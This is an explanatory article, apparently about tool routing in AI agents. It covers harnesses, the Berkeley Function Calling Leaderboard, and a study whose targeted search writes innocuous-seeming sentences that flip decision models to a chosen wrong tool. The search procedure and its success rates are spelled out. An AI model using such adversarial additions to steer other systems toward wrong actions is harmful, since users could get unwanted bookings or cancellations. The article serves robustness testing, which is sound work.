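# How Conversational Context Changes the Tools Language Models Choose

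## How a language model picks a tool

A language model produces text and cannot look up a price or reserve a room on its own. Developers therefore connect it to tools, also called functions, which are operations such as a search or a booking that other software runs when the model calls them. Tool choice, also called tool routing or function selection, is the decision about which tool to call next. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks one step after another towards a goal, and it makes this decision many times in a single task.

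The choice depends on context, which is everything the model reads when it chooses: the earlier messages, the results of earlier tool calls, the list of tools and the latest request. Much of this text should influence the choice, but some of it does so when it shouldn't. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) searched for short, natural-sounding sentences that left the correct answer unchanged, and found many that made a model switch from the correct option to a wrong one, both in tool choice and in exam-style questions. They tested three specialised decision models and one small general language model, so their results may not apply to the large models behind chat assistants.

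### From message to executed call

A language model relies on the software around it, called the harness, to supply its context, read its choices and run the tools. Li (2026) points out in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* that a harness must make many small decisions besides which tool to use, including whether a request needs a tool at all and whether a retrieved text is relevant.

A hypothetical travel assistant has three tools, `search_hotels`, `book_hotel` and `cancel_booking`. When a user writes, "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for Friday night," the harness sends the model that message along with the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a tool schema for each tool. A tool schema has a name, a description and the parameters that the tool accepts. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. Its description is "Retrieves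 current weather for the given location", and its parameters are a location and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The model receives each schema as text. OpenAI inserts the schemas into the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation, in a syntax it has trained its models on. The tool list therefore takes up room in the context, and developers pay for it like any other input.

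The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. Here the call would name `search_hotels` and give Lisbon and Friday's date as arguments. The model can get the tool and the arguments wrong independently. It might call `search_hotels` with the wrong Friday, or choose the wrong tool, `book_hotel`, and give it the right date.

The call has no effect outside the model until the harness runs it. The harness reads the tool name in the call, finds the matching code, runs it with the arguments and adds the result to the conversation, with an identifier that links it to the call. It then sends the model a second request containing the tool schemas, the original message, the call and the result. The model either writes its answer ("I found three hotels") or calls another tool, which repeats the process. Each round lengthens the context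 for the next choice. OpenAI also requires the harness to pass back the intermediate working that reasoning models produce before they answer.

By default, OpenAI's models may call no tool, one tool or several. Developers can use a setting to require at least one call, force a particular tool, limit the model to a subset of the list, or rule out calls altogether. Another setting, strict mode, makes every call conform to its schema, which prevents errors such as a missing date or an invented parameter. Strict mode does not affect whether the model picks the right tool, so a valid call to `cancel_booking` can still cancel a trip that the user wanted to keep.

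### Three ways to obtain the choice

In the loop above, the model chooses a tool by writing the call one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, and the choice is fixed once the tool's name is complete. The large general models that OpenAI offers to developers work this way. The model writes both the tool's name and its arguments in one pass, and a reasoning model can work through the problem first. However, Li notes that a harness that prompts a large model for every small decision uses hundreds of milliseconds and a full generation on a problem with only a few possible answers. The finished call also contains no probabilities for the tools the model didn't choose.

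A harness can instead use a language model as a scorer. It numbers the tools, prompts the model for the next one, and computes the probability that the model would continue with each number, without having it generate any text. One of the four systems that Xu and colleagues tested does this with Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The remaining way is to ask a decision model, which returns a probability for each option in a fixed list instead of free text. The best-known example is Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI hosts on its own servers and opened to early users on 15 September 2026. A program sends Jev a "state" (a description of the situation) and one or more questions of a set type. According to *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026), a Choice question selects among candidate options, a Noul question asks for a yes-or-no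 judgement, and a Score question rates the input against predefined levels. Tool choice fits the Choice type, with the conversation as the state and each tool schema as an option. Xu and colleagues set up their tool-choice tests this way.

Von, an open model with 395 million parameters, produces all its probabilities at once rather than token by token. OpenSourceJev is an open imitation of Jev that puts a similar interface on top of Qwen3-1.7B. Li tested another open model, LAYA, against Jev. Microsoft has since released a competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1. In *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, Smith (2026) describes it as built for routing, classification and similar work. Ling and colleagues counted 2,170 public projects that used Jev within about a week of its release, 132 of them mainly for routing requests to models and tools.

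The distinction between a scored language model and a decision model is small, and OpenSourceJev is a borderline case. It uses the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) as the plain Qwen scorer, but it rates the options by name, whereas the plain scorer rates numbered labels. Before Xu and colleagues added any text, they tested both on 100 tool choices from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of how well models call functions. OpenSourceJev picked the correct tool 76 times and the plain scorer 22 times. Because the weights are identical, the gap must come from how each system presents and scores the options. A result for "Qwen3-1.7B" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the harness posed the question.

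Decision models do not write prose, so something else has to supply free-form arguments such as the wording of an email. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that TypeSafe envisions a large language model handling the complex task while a decision model makes the small, repeated decisions along the way. The attraction is price and speed. Li's calls to Jev cost about $32 per million decisions. The typical delay was 83 milliseconds from one site and 325 from another, so much of it evidently depended on the network.

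### From scores to probabilities

When a model scores its options, a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_c is the score of option c, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all options in the list. For the plain Qwen scorer, s_c is the logarithm of the probability that the model continues with the label of option c. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one.

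Suppose the travel assistant has shown its user three hotels, and the user replies, "Book the second one." The correct tool is `book_hotel`. The three tools have invented scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Now suppose the user's message also includes the remark, "My sister searched for ages before she found a place she liked in Lisbon." The request is the same, but suppose the mention of searching adds 2.0 to the score of `search_hotels` and leaves the other scores unchanged.

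| Tool | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `book_hotel` | 2.0 | 0.79 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| `search_hotels` | 0.5 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| `cancel_booking` | −1.0 | 0.04 | −1.0 | 0.02 |

The assistant would now start a new search instead of booking the hotel. The score of `book_hotel` did not change, but its probability fell by more than half because the probabilities of all the options must sum to one. Context can therefore reverse a choice by raising a rival tool's score, even if the right tool's score stays the same. In a real model, an added sentence would shift all three scores at once, but the example changes only one to show that this is enough to reverse the choice.

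The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. `search_hotels` starts 1.5 behind `book_hotel`, so it needs a boost of more than 1.5 to be chosen. A boost of 1.0 leaves `book_hotel` in front but cuts its probability from 0.79 to 0.60. That would not affect a harness that reads only the name of the winning tool, but it might affect one that acts on the probability. Jev's users receive probabilities and not raw scores, but if those probabilities come from a softmax, users can still measure such shifts, because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

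Because the formula's probabilities add up to one over the listed options, some tool ranks highest even when none suits the request. A harness can guard against this by listing "no tool" as an option or by asking beforehand whether the request needs a tool. But that decision can also be wrong. When Li asked two decision models whether requests needed a tool, Jev wrongly classified 40.0% of the requests that needed none as needing one, and LAYA did so for 74.7%.

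### Accuracy, calibration and stability

A good tool chooser needs several properties, and scoring high on one does not guarantee the others. Accuracy, the share of choices that are correct, depends on the test as well as the model. Li gave Jev version 1.13.0 a request and a list containing the correct tool and 1 to 49 others drawn at random. Jev picked correctly at least 98.8% of the time at every list length. Xu and colleagues gave the same version 100 choices from the middle of longer dialogues, where the alternatives were the other tools available in that dialogue, and it got 70 right. Both tests used items from the Berkeley leaderboard.

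A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its choices are right. TypeSafe aims to train Jev so that answers it assigns a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of the company. Li found that 26% of the answers LAYA gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong, whereas good calibration would allow at most 10%. A model can also be well calibrated for one kind of decision and poorly calibrated for another. When asked whether a cheap or a strong language model should handle a request, Jev answered "cheap" 99.5% of the time and was right in half the cases, no better than chance. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.477.

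A common repair for poor calibration is to divide all scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 give 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13 instead of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The top tool's probability drops and the order of the tools stays the same, so a temperature can reduce overconfidence but cannot correct a wrong choice. It also cannot undo the switch in the hotel example, since `search_hotels` would still be ahead after the remark about the sister.

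A model's choice is stable under context if it stays the same when the text changes in ways that don't affect the correct answer. In Li's tests, reversing the order of the options changed 30.3% of LAYA's decisions, against 1.8% of Jev's. Chance variation does not explain the difference, because when Li repeated 420 cases without any change, LAYA gave the same answer every time and Jev changed only one. But a model that is stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another. Xu and colleagues report that Jev gave the correct answer to a question on climate ethics with a probability of 0.97. After they added one sentence about consequences for later generations, which was irrelevant to the definition the question asked for, Jev favoured a wrong option with a probability of 0.54. This was an exam question, not a tool choice, but it is the same kind of failure as in the hotel example,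 and measuring accuracy on the original question would not have revealed it.

### Why a model cannot ignore context

Surrounding text can mislead a model, but the model can't disregard everything except the latest request, because some requests depend on earlier turns. For example, "Book the second one" refers to a list in an earlier turn. Without that list, the model cannot fill in the hotel, and in an assistant that also reserves restaurant tables, it could not even pick the tool. Li came across a real case by accident, when a programming error left the user's request out of an early build of the test on whether a request needs a tool. Jev scored 31% without the request and 78.7% once it was restored.

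Harness developers have to leave something out. According to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, Jev keeps no memory between requests, so the harness must supply the state each time, within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and unnecessary material lowers accuracy. Trimming is risky because the developer has to write the rule for what to cut before knowing which detail a later request will depend on. A short, accurate summary saying that the user looked at hotels in Lisbon would lose the order of the list.

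A sentence's wording isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. The remark about the sister's long search leaves `book_hotel` as the right tool. If the user had added "Actually, search again, I'm coming on Saturday", the right tool would have been `search_hotels`. Both additions are single sentences about searching for a hotel, so a filter that removed such sentences to stop the first from affecting the choice would also remove the instruction in the second.

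## What the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard measures

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, run the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from which Li and Xu and colleagues took their tool-choice items. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, write that no standard test existed before because it is hard to judge automatically whether a call is valid and to collect a wide range of real functions. Salesforce, which works with the Berkeley group on a spoken version of the benchmark, traces the project to 2022, when the group could find no open model that called functions reliably. The group trained its own model and then needed a way to evaluate it.

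The benchmark has grown over four versions, and V4 includes most of the earlier tests. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the manual for an evaluation tool that runs the benchmark's own software, lists 22 subsets with 5,106 items in total. Some items test little besides tool choice, while others test whether a model can fill in arguments, refrain from calling any tool, or finish a task with many steps.

### Single calls and the syntax-tree check

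V1 consists of requests that a model can satisfy in one reply. A `simple` item offers one tool. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), which tests models on BFCL, gives the example "Convert 150 Euros to Canadian dollars", with the tool `currency_conversion.convert`. A `multiple` item offers several tools, of which the model should call one. A `parallel` item requires several calls at once, for instance to save a game at stage 7 in easy mode and at stage 3 in hard mode. A `parallel_multiple` item requires several calls and offers several tools. The 550 `simple` items, which cover Python, Java and JavaScript, involve no choice between tools, so a model can do well on them without being able to tell tools apart.

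The checker for these items parses the call without running it. This produces an abstract syntax tree, which shows the call's structure with the tool's name at the top and each argument on a branch below. The checker then compares the tree with the expected tool name, the parameters in the tool schema and the expected values. Patil and colleagues point out that this method scales easily to thousands of functions.

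One `multiple` item gives the model the request "What's the area of a circle with a radius of 10?" and the tools `geometry.area_circle` and `plot_sine_wave`. The first row below shows the expected call, and the other rows are invented.

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `geometry.area_circle(radius=10)` | Accepted | Name, parameter and value all match |
| `geometry.area_circle( radius = 10 )` | Accepted | Extra spaces leave the tree unchanged |
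| `plot_sine_wave(...)` | Rejected | Wrong tool |
| `geometry.area_circle(r=10)` | Rejected | The schema has no parameter `r` |
| `geometry.area_circle(radius="ten")` | Rejected | Text in place of a number |
| `geometry.area_circle(radius=20)` | Rejected | Wrong value |

Only one of the four rejected calls uses the wrong tool. The other three have the right tool but the wrong argument. All four count equally against the model, so an analyst has to compare the tool names in the saved calls to find out how often a model picks the wrong tool.

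Some model interfaces don't allow dots in function names, so a model may have to write `geometry_area_circle` for `geometry.area_circle`. By default, EvalScope converts between the two spellings. With this setting off, the checker could mark a correct choice as wrong.

Earlier versions also included items that the checker scored by running the model's call and comparing the result. One example appears in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial copy of the benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute. A loaded die lands on six 60% of the time, and the user wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A model could instead count the rolls that are not sixes, with k=15 and p=0.4, and get the same probability. Comparing results would accept that call, rounding aside, but comparing arguments would reject it. The item offers only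 one tool, and the copy covers only the item's subset, `exec_simple`, so a "BFCL score" from this copy doesn't measure how well a model chooses between tools.

### Requests from users, and requests that need no tool

The Berkeley group wrote or selected the first items itself. In August 2024 it released V2, called Live, which added functions and requests from companies and hobbyists. The Live requests vary more in length, from 47 to 1,247 characters, compared with 57 to 303 for the original single-tool Python requests, according to EvalScope. Live also has far more items that require choosing between tools. Its `live_multiple` subset, with 1,053 items, is the largest in the benchmark.

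These requests are closer to what a deployed assistant receives, and they include details that don't affect which tool to choose. But each item appears with only one wording, so when a model fails on a long request, we can't tell from the result alone whether the extra detail misled it or the underlying request was too hard.

In the irrelevance tests, none of the available tools suits the request, so the model should not call any. One item asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres. The only tool available is `determine_body_mass_index`, which takes a person's weight in kilograms and height in metres. The request contains a height in the right unit, so a model that matches words to parameters might call the tool and invent a weight.

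V4 has 1,124 irrelevance items, 884 of them from Live. It also has 16 `live_relevance` items for the opposite case, in which a suitable tool is available, but these don't count towards the final score. A model that never called a tool would therefore get full marks in the irrelevance category. It would lose marks in the other categories, where most tasks require calls, so the irrelevance score is only informative alongside the others.

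The irrelevance tests suit models that write text, since these can answer in words, but a decision model needs a "no tool" option or a separate question.

### Tasks that run over several turns

V3, released in September 2024, introduced conversations in which a model makes a series of calls and each result affects what it should do next. Comparing syntax trees works less well here because more than one sequence of calls may be correct. For example, if a user wants to cancel a hotel for Friday and book one for Saturday, an assistant could make the two calls in either order. BFCL therefore uses a state-based check, which runs the calls in a simulated system and compares the system's state with the correct state at the end of each turn. In the hotel example, both orders leave one booking for Saturday and none for Friday, so both pass.

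The state shows whether the calls had the right effect, but it shows less about individual choices. A wrong choice early in a conversation can spoil the results of later calls, and the task then counts as one failure no matter how many later choices were sound. A comparison of states alone would also miss an unnecessary search, because searching doesn't change the bookings. CONFETTI, another function-calling benchmark, scores individual turns of a conversation, which makes mistakes easier to locate.

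The multi-turn category has four subsets of 200 tasks each. `multi_turn_base` contains the standard tasks. In `multi_turn_miss_param`, the user leaves out a detail a tool requires, and the model should ask for it instead of making it up. `multi_turn_miss_func` leaves out a function the task requires, and `multi_turn_long_context` lengthens the context.

The long-context subset is the most relevant to how surrounding text affects a model. Its user messages average 808 characters, the same as in the base subset, so the added length must come from elsewhere in the context, such as the results of tool calls. A lower score than on the base subset would suggest that the added length makes the tasks harder for a model, but it would not show which text caused the drop, or whether the model chose a wrong tool or misread a result.

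### Web search, memory and prompt format

V4 followed in 2025 with tests of what its developers see as building blocks for agents. The web search subsets contain 100 questions in two versions. In one version, the search tool returns short extracts from the pages it finds. In the other, the model has to decide without extracts whether to open a page or search again. These tests use SerpAPI, a live commercial search service. Search results change over time, so the same model can receive different context for the same question on another day and score differently for that reason alone.

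The memory subsets test whether a model can store information and find it again. Each of three storage methods has 155 items: a table of labelled entries, a store that retrieves passages by similarity of meaning, and a running summary that the model keeps rewriting. The software runs a round to fill the memory before the test questions begin, so a model may fail a question because it chose the wrong memory tool or because it saved the wrong thing earlier.

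The format-sensitivity test varies the form of the prompt, such as the notation for tools and calls, but not the content of the conversation. It can show that a model makes the right call under one notation and the wrong one under another, which matters to anyone writing a harness. It could not detect the error in the hotel example, because the notation stayed the same and a remark about a sister's long search led the assistant towards `search_hotels`.

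### How the parts add up

EvalScope gives the following weights for the overall V4 score. Format sensitivity is not part of the formula.

| Category | Content | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | Single calls, mostly from V1 | 1,150 | 10% |
| Live | Single calls contributed by users | 1,351 | 10% |
| Hallucination | Requests that no available tool suits | 1,124 | 10% |
| Multi-turn | Tasks over several turns | 800 | 30% |
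| Agentic | Web search and memory | 665 | 40% |

A trial run in the manual of EvalScope, a third party, is consistent with these weights. The run used the benchmark's package to test qwen-plus, a general language model from Alibaba, on ten items per subset. The model scored 85% in both single-call categories, 95% on hallucination, 37.5% on multi-turn tasks and 35.8% on agentic tasks. Applying the weights to these scores gives 52.1%, the same as the run's overall score. Ten items per subset are too few to judge the model, but the pattern fits what Patil and colleagues found across many models. The best models excelled at single calls, while memory, dynamic decisions and long tasks remained difficult.

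The trial run can also be used to work out how much tool choice contributes to the overall score. The non-live score had a weight of 10% and was the average of the scores for `simple`, `multiple`, `parallel` and `parallel_multiple`, so a model could fail every `multiple` item and lose only 2.5 points overall. Live also has a weight of 10%, so `multiple` and `live_multiple` together can account for at most 12.5% of the overall score. The multi-turn and agentic tasks involve many more tool choices, but their scores also depend on planning, arguments and reading results. A five-point rise in the overall score could therefore come entirely from better use of memory.

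Incomplete runs can also lower the score. According to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the guide to the official package, any category a tester skips counts as zero in the summary scores. According to EvalScope, web search results may all be zero if the tester has no working SerpAPI account. In the trial run, web search made up half of the agentic score, and qwen-plus got 55% of those items right. Without a search account, the same model would have scored about 41% overall instead of 52%.

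Published V4 scores therefore call for caution, especially when they come from developers. In May 2026, the highest score listed on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, was 72.9%, for Alibaba's large general model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The site had scores for only eight models, all reported by their own developers and none independently verified. Its list is not the official leaderboard, where another model may have scored higher.

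### Why a high score does not establish stability

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 tool-choice items right, and gets 70 right again after a tester adds a harmless remark to every request. It may have got the same 70 right both times, or only 40 of them, with 30 right choices turning wrong and 30 wrong choices turning right. In the second case, the remark changed the outcome on 60 items but left the score at 70%.

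A tester can tell these cases apart only by presenting the same item with different surrounding text and comparing the choices one by one. BFCL's overall score doesn't include this comparison. Huanzhi Mao, who helped create BFCL, also co-wrote *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* with Waqas, Golthi and colleagues. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* acknowledges that benchmarks such as BFCL have supported confidence in advanced function-calling models, but argues that developers still know little about how robust these models are over a whole conversation.

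In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) used a subset of BFCL to look for this kind of weakness. They reworded requests as a user naturally might, and they added tools related in meaning to the ones already available. They tested some of the best function-calling models of the time. Unlike the decision models in the JevOut study, these models had to produce complete calls, with arguments.

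A drop in score after such changes doesn't necessarily mean the model made an error. Suppose a tester rewords the currency request as "I have 150 euros, what is that in Canadian money?", and the model now writes `from_currency='euro'` instead of `'EUR'`. If the expected answer contains only `'EUR'`, the checker will reject the new call, even though some converters would accept both forms. Other converters would fail, making the error real. In either case the model still chose the right tool, so the lower score wouldn't be evidence that rewording affects tool choice.

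Comparing only the tool names would remove this problem for reworded requests, but it would not be enough for added tools, because a new tool may do the job as well as the expected one. For instance, if a tester adds `shapes.circle_area` to the circle item, a model could sensibly call it, but a checker that accepts only `geometry.area_circle` would mark the call wrong. Someone therefore has to check that each added tool is unsuitable before counting a call to it as an error.

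### Turning V4 into a test of the next tool

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of arguments by removing them from the task. They took multi-turn conversations from V4 and stopped each at a checkpoint, where the model has to choose its next tool. The model received the conversation up to that point, including completed tool calls. The correct answer was the tool that BFCL's solution calls next.

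The researchers kept a checkpoint only if the solution had exactly one next function and at least three functions were available. They also removed duplicates with the same conversation, options and answer. They then used a fixed rule based on the items' identifiers to select 50 checkpoints for developing the method and 100 others for the test, balanced across the benchmark's categories. The rule kept them from picking items on which they expected a model to fail.

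On the 100 test items, before any text was added, the four systems had the following accuracies:

| System | Type | Correct choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceJev | Decision interface on Qwen3-1.7B | 76 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Hosted decision model | 70 |
| Von 1.0 | Open decision model with 395 million parameters | 57 |
| Plain Qwen scorer | Qwen3-1.7B scoring numbered options | 22 |

With only 100 items, the test doesn't establish whether OpenSourceJev or Jev is better. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 67% to 83% for OpenSourceJev and from 60% to 78% for Jev. The plain scorer's 22% is clearly lower, but it isn't necessarily worse than guessing, which would average one in three correct on items with three options and less on items with more.

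These figures aren't comparable with leaderboard scores. A checkpoint is easier than a whole BFCL task because the model only has to choose one function, without filling in its arguments or completing later steps. The conversation before each checkpoint has gone correctly, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. Every checkpoint also has a correct next function, so the test doesn't cover cases where the model should call nothing.

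The conversion is stricter than the original benchmark in one respect, though. BFCL's state-based check allows different routes to the same result, whereas a checkpoint accepts only the next function in the official solution. Suppose a user wants to move a file, and the official solution moves it immediately. A model that first lists the folder's files to check the name would get the checkpoint wrong, although it could still complete the task. Some of the 30 items Jev got wrong may be of this kind, so its 70% score might understate how often it makes a reasonable choice.

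Xu and colleagues used only items that a system had initially answered correctly for their main experiment, which left very few choices for the plain Qwen scorer. They then added text to the user's last message, without changing the earlier conversation or the tool schemas, and found additions that made each of the four systems switch to a wrong tool.

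## How harmless added sentences change the tool a model picks

The experiment by Xu and colleagues builds on a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to reading-test passages. The added sentences didn't change the correct answers, but the language systems being tested did much worse. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether background sentences could also mislead a model that picks from a fixed list, and whether they could steer it to a particular wrong option.

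### The target and the rules for added text

For each item that a system initially gets right, the researchers choose the most probable wrong tool as the target. If a model in the hotel example reads "Book the second one" and gives `book_hotel` a probability of 0.90, `search_hotels` 0.08 and `cancel_booking` 0.02, the target is `search_hotels`. It remains the target even if an added sentence makes `cancel_booking` more likely.

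Each addition is one to four sentences long. In tool-choice items, additions go only into the user's last message, and the original text stays unchanged. They may introduce facts or shift the emphasis, but they must fit the conversation and leave the correct tool as the only correct one. They also may not tell the model what to select, which distinguishes the experiment from prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow.

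A targeted flip is a change from the correct tool to the target. The targeted flip rate (TFR) is the share of initially correct choices for which the search finds at least one targeted flip within a fixed number of tries, B:

TFR(B) = (1 / |U|) Σ_u max_z I_u(z)

U is the set of initially correct choices, and |U| is its size. I_u(z) is 1 if addition z makes the model pick the target for choice u, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is taken over the additions tested within B tries, so a choice counts only once even if several additions flip it. A try is one call to the tested system with an addition that has passed the checks, and B was 64.

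The TFR's denominator includes choices that no addition flips and choices for which no addition passes the checks. The TFR counts only switches to the target tool. In the hotel example, the target is `search_hotels`, so a switch from `book_hotel` to `cancel_booking` would not count, even though the user might well find an unwanted cancellation worse than an unwanted search.

### Measuring progress before the choice changes

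An addition can bring a model closer to the target without changing its choice. To detect this, Xu and colleagues compute a log margin, the logarithm of the target's probability divided by that of its strongest competitor:

m = log [ (p(target) + ε) / (p(strongest competitor) + ε) ]

The strongest competitor is the most probable option apart from the target, and at the start this is always the correct tool. The small constant ε keeps the formula defined when a probability is zero. The margin is negative when another tool is more probable than the target, and becomes positive once the target is the most probable tool. The following probabilities are invented.

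| User's last message | `book_hotel` (correct) | `search_hotels` (target) | `cancel_booking` | Margin | Tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book the second one." | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −2.42 | `book_hotel` |
| The same, plus "My sister spent weeks comparing places in Lisbon." | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.69 | `book_hotel` |
| The same, plus "She says new ones open there every month." | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.24 | `search_hotels` |

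The first remark raises the margin by 1.73, more than two thirds of the distance to zero, but doesn't change the model's choice. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the score of `search_hotels` has risen by 1.73 relative to that of `book_hotel`. The second remark only has to cover the remaining distance to change the choice. A tester who recorded only the tool's name would conclude that the first remark had no effect.

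Raising the target's probability isn't always enough to make the model pick it. A different remark might raise `search_hotels` to 0.40 and `cancel_booking` to 0.45. The target would then be more likely than in the second row of the table, but the model would cancel a booking instead of searching. The margin would be −0.12, correctly showing that the target is still less likely than another tool.

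The researchers published a real sequence of this kind for the climate-ethics question in the first section, where Jev initially gave the target a probability of 0.01. Adding a sentence about the delayed ecological effects of present actions raised that probability to 0.09 and the margin from −4.57 to −2.30, but Jev still answered correctly. The next sentence, about responsibility being spread over billions of people, had the opposite effect, raising the probability of the correct option to 1.00 after rounding. The sentence that flipped the answer came from the same search. All three sentences were fluent and on topic, so it would have been hard to predict from reading them which one would change the answer.

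### How the search works

Gemma4-12B, an open language model from Google with 12 billion parameters, writes the additions. It receives the conversation, the tools, the correct choice and the target, and must write one background sentence that makes the target more plausible without making it correct. Simple software checks then remove empty sentences, repeats and phrases that openly state an answer.

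A separate run of the same Gemma model compares the item with and without the addition. It checks whether the text still reads naturally and whether the same tool is still the only correct one. The researchers tell this checker which tool is correct but withhold the target and the probabilities, so it can't favour additions that look likely to succeed. If it rejects a sentence, the writer gets one more attempt.

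The search has up to four rounds with 16 places each, which is where the limit of 64 tries comes from. In the first round, every new sentence goes into the original message. In later rounds, four places start afresh from the original and twelve extend earlier attempts. The software distributes those twelve according to the margins, giving attempt j this share:

share_j = 0.9 × exp(m_j) / Σ_k exp(m_k) + 0.1 / N

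N is the number of attempts on record, including the original message. If the record held only the first two rows of the hotel table, the message with the sister's remark would get about 81% of the places and the original about 19%. The search therefore concentrates on additions that have already moved the model towards the target. The second term in the formula keeps a small share for the others, because a poor first sentence might still work well with a second one.

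The search ends after four rounds, or earlier if a completed round has produced a flip with a probability of at least 0.7 for the target. Across all tasks and systems, Gemma wrote an average of 47.6 sentences per item, and the tested system received an average of 41.9 of the resulting texts. The researchers picked one successful addition for each of Jev's flipped decisions across all tasks, and the median length of these additions was 31 words.

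### What the search found

Xu and colleagues compared the search with two simpler procedures that each allow one sentence and one attempt. For the neutral sentence, Gemma writes background without being told the target. For the aimed sentence, Gemma is told the target but gets no feedback from the tested system. Both sentences go through the same checks as in the search. The table shows how many initially correct tool choices each procedure changed to the target.

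| System | Initially correct | One neutral sentence | One aimed sentence | Search, up to 64 tries | 95% interval for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70 | 1 (1.4%) | 28 (40.0%) | 60 (85.7%) | 76–92% |
| OpenSourceJev | 76 | 3 (3.9%) | 14 (18.4%) | 67 (88.2%) | 79–94% |
| Von | 57 | 5 (8.8%) | 19 (33.3%) | 46 (80.7%) | 69–89% |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 22 | 0 (0%) | 3 (13.6%) | 11 (50.0%) | 31–69% |

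The search flipped at least four in five of the initially correct choices for each of the three decision models. It flipped a smaller share for the plain Qwen scorer, but this is weak evidence that the scorer is more stable, because it started with only 22 correct choices and these may have been the easiest items. OpenSourceJev runs on the same weights, and the search flipped 67 of its 76 correct choices.

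In a further test, Gemma wrote four aimed sentences per item, each independently of the others, and at least one of them flipped Jev's choice in 37 of the 70 cases Jev had answered correctly. With up to 64 independent sentences per item, a single sentence was enough to flip the choice in 45 cases, so four attempts were enough for most of the flips found. The true number of choices that one sentence can flip may be higher than 45.

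The full search reached 60 flips, 15 more than independent writing. Unlike independent writing, the search builds on attempts that have moved the margin, and it can combine up to four sentences. The comparison doesn't show how many of the extra flips came from the feedback and how many from the greater length.

Training Gemma to write additions made little difference for tool choice. The researchers trained it on successful additions from development items, then had it write complete additions of one to four sentences for new items, with one attempt per item. Flips rose from 82 to 111 out of 508 across all tasks, but only from 30 to 33 out of 70 on the tool-choice items. With four attempts per tool-choice item, flips fell from 39 to 38. An ordinary 12-billion-parameter model apparently needs no special training to write sentences that mislead Jev about tools.

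### Finding a harmful sentence is different from meeting one

Jev's 85.7% means that for 60 of 70 choices, the search found at least one harmful addition among up to 64 that a model had written for that purpose. It doesn't measure how likely an ordinary user's remark is to lead to the wrong tool. The neutral sentence is closer to that situation, and it flipped one choice in 70.

The neutral figure also has weaknesses. With one flip in 70, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 7.7%. The count includes only switches to the target, so a neutral sentence that made Jev pick a third tool was counted as harmless. Sentences that Gemma writes as neutral background also may not resemble what people type to an assistant. People may innocently mention things that other tools handle, as in the remark about the sister.

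The number of tries also makes the two percentages hard to compare. If every neutral sentence independently had a 1-in-70 chance of flipping any given choice, 64 of them would flip about 60% of choices at least once. That figure is certainly too high, because some choices are much easier to flip than others. Under the same assumptions, aimed sentences with a 40% success rate should flip practically every choice within 64 tries, but they flipped only 64.3%. Xu and colleagues tried 64 independent sentences per item only in the aimed version. Doing the same with neutral sentences would show how much of the search's success depends on aiming at a target and how much on the number of tries.

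Irrelevant text can also have larger effects without any search. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested decision models that read both images and text, and found that adding one irrelevant background record changed about 12% of decisions on average. Adding four records instead of one barely changed that average. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that an irrelevant dice value affected a sentencing estimate by Jev, although the facts of the case had not changed. These results are not about tool choice, but they suggest that the low rate for neutral sentences may not carry over to other kinds of irrelevant text.

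The added sentences in the tool-choice items are part of the user's own last message. An outsider could normally put text there only if the user pasted in an email or web page that the outsider wrote. A harmful addition is more likely to come from the user, who mentions something true and relevant to the trip and unintentionally makes the model more likely to pick the wrong tool. For that case, the search works as a stress test that shows the weak spots exist, but not how often users hit them.

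### Whether the additions were really harmless

The findings hold only if the added sentence doesn't change which tool is correct. If the user had written "Book the second one. I haven't decided on the dates yet", a model would have good reason not to book, so switching tools would not be an error. A search that tests dozens of sentences per item may find exactly those that change the correct tool in ways the checker misses.

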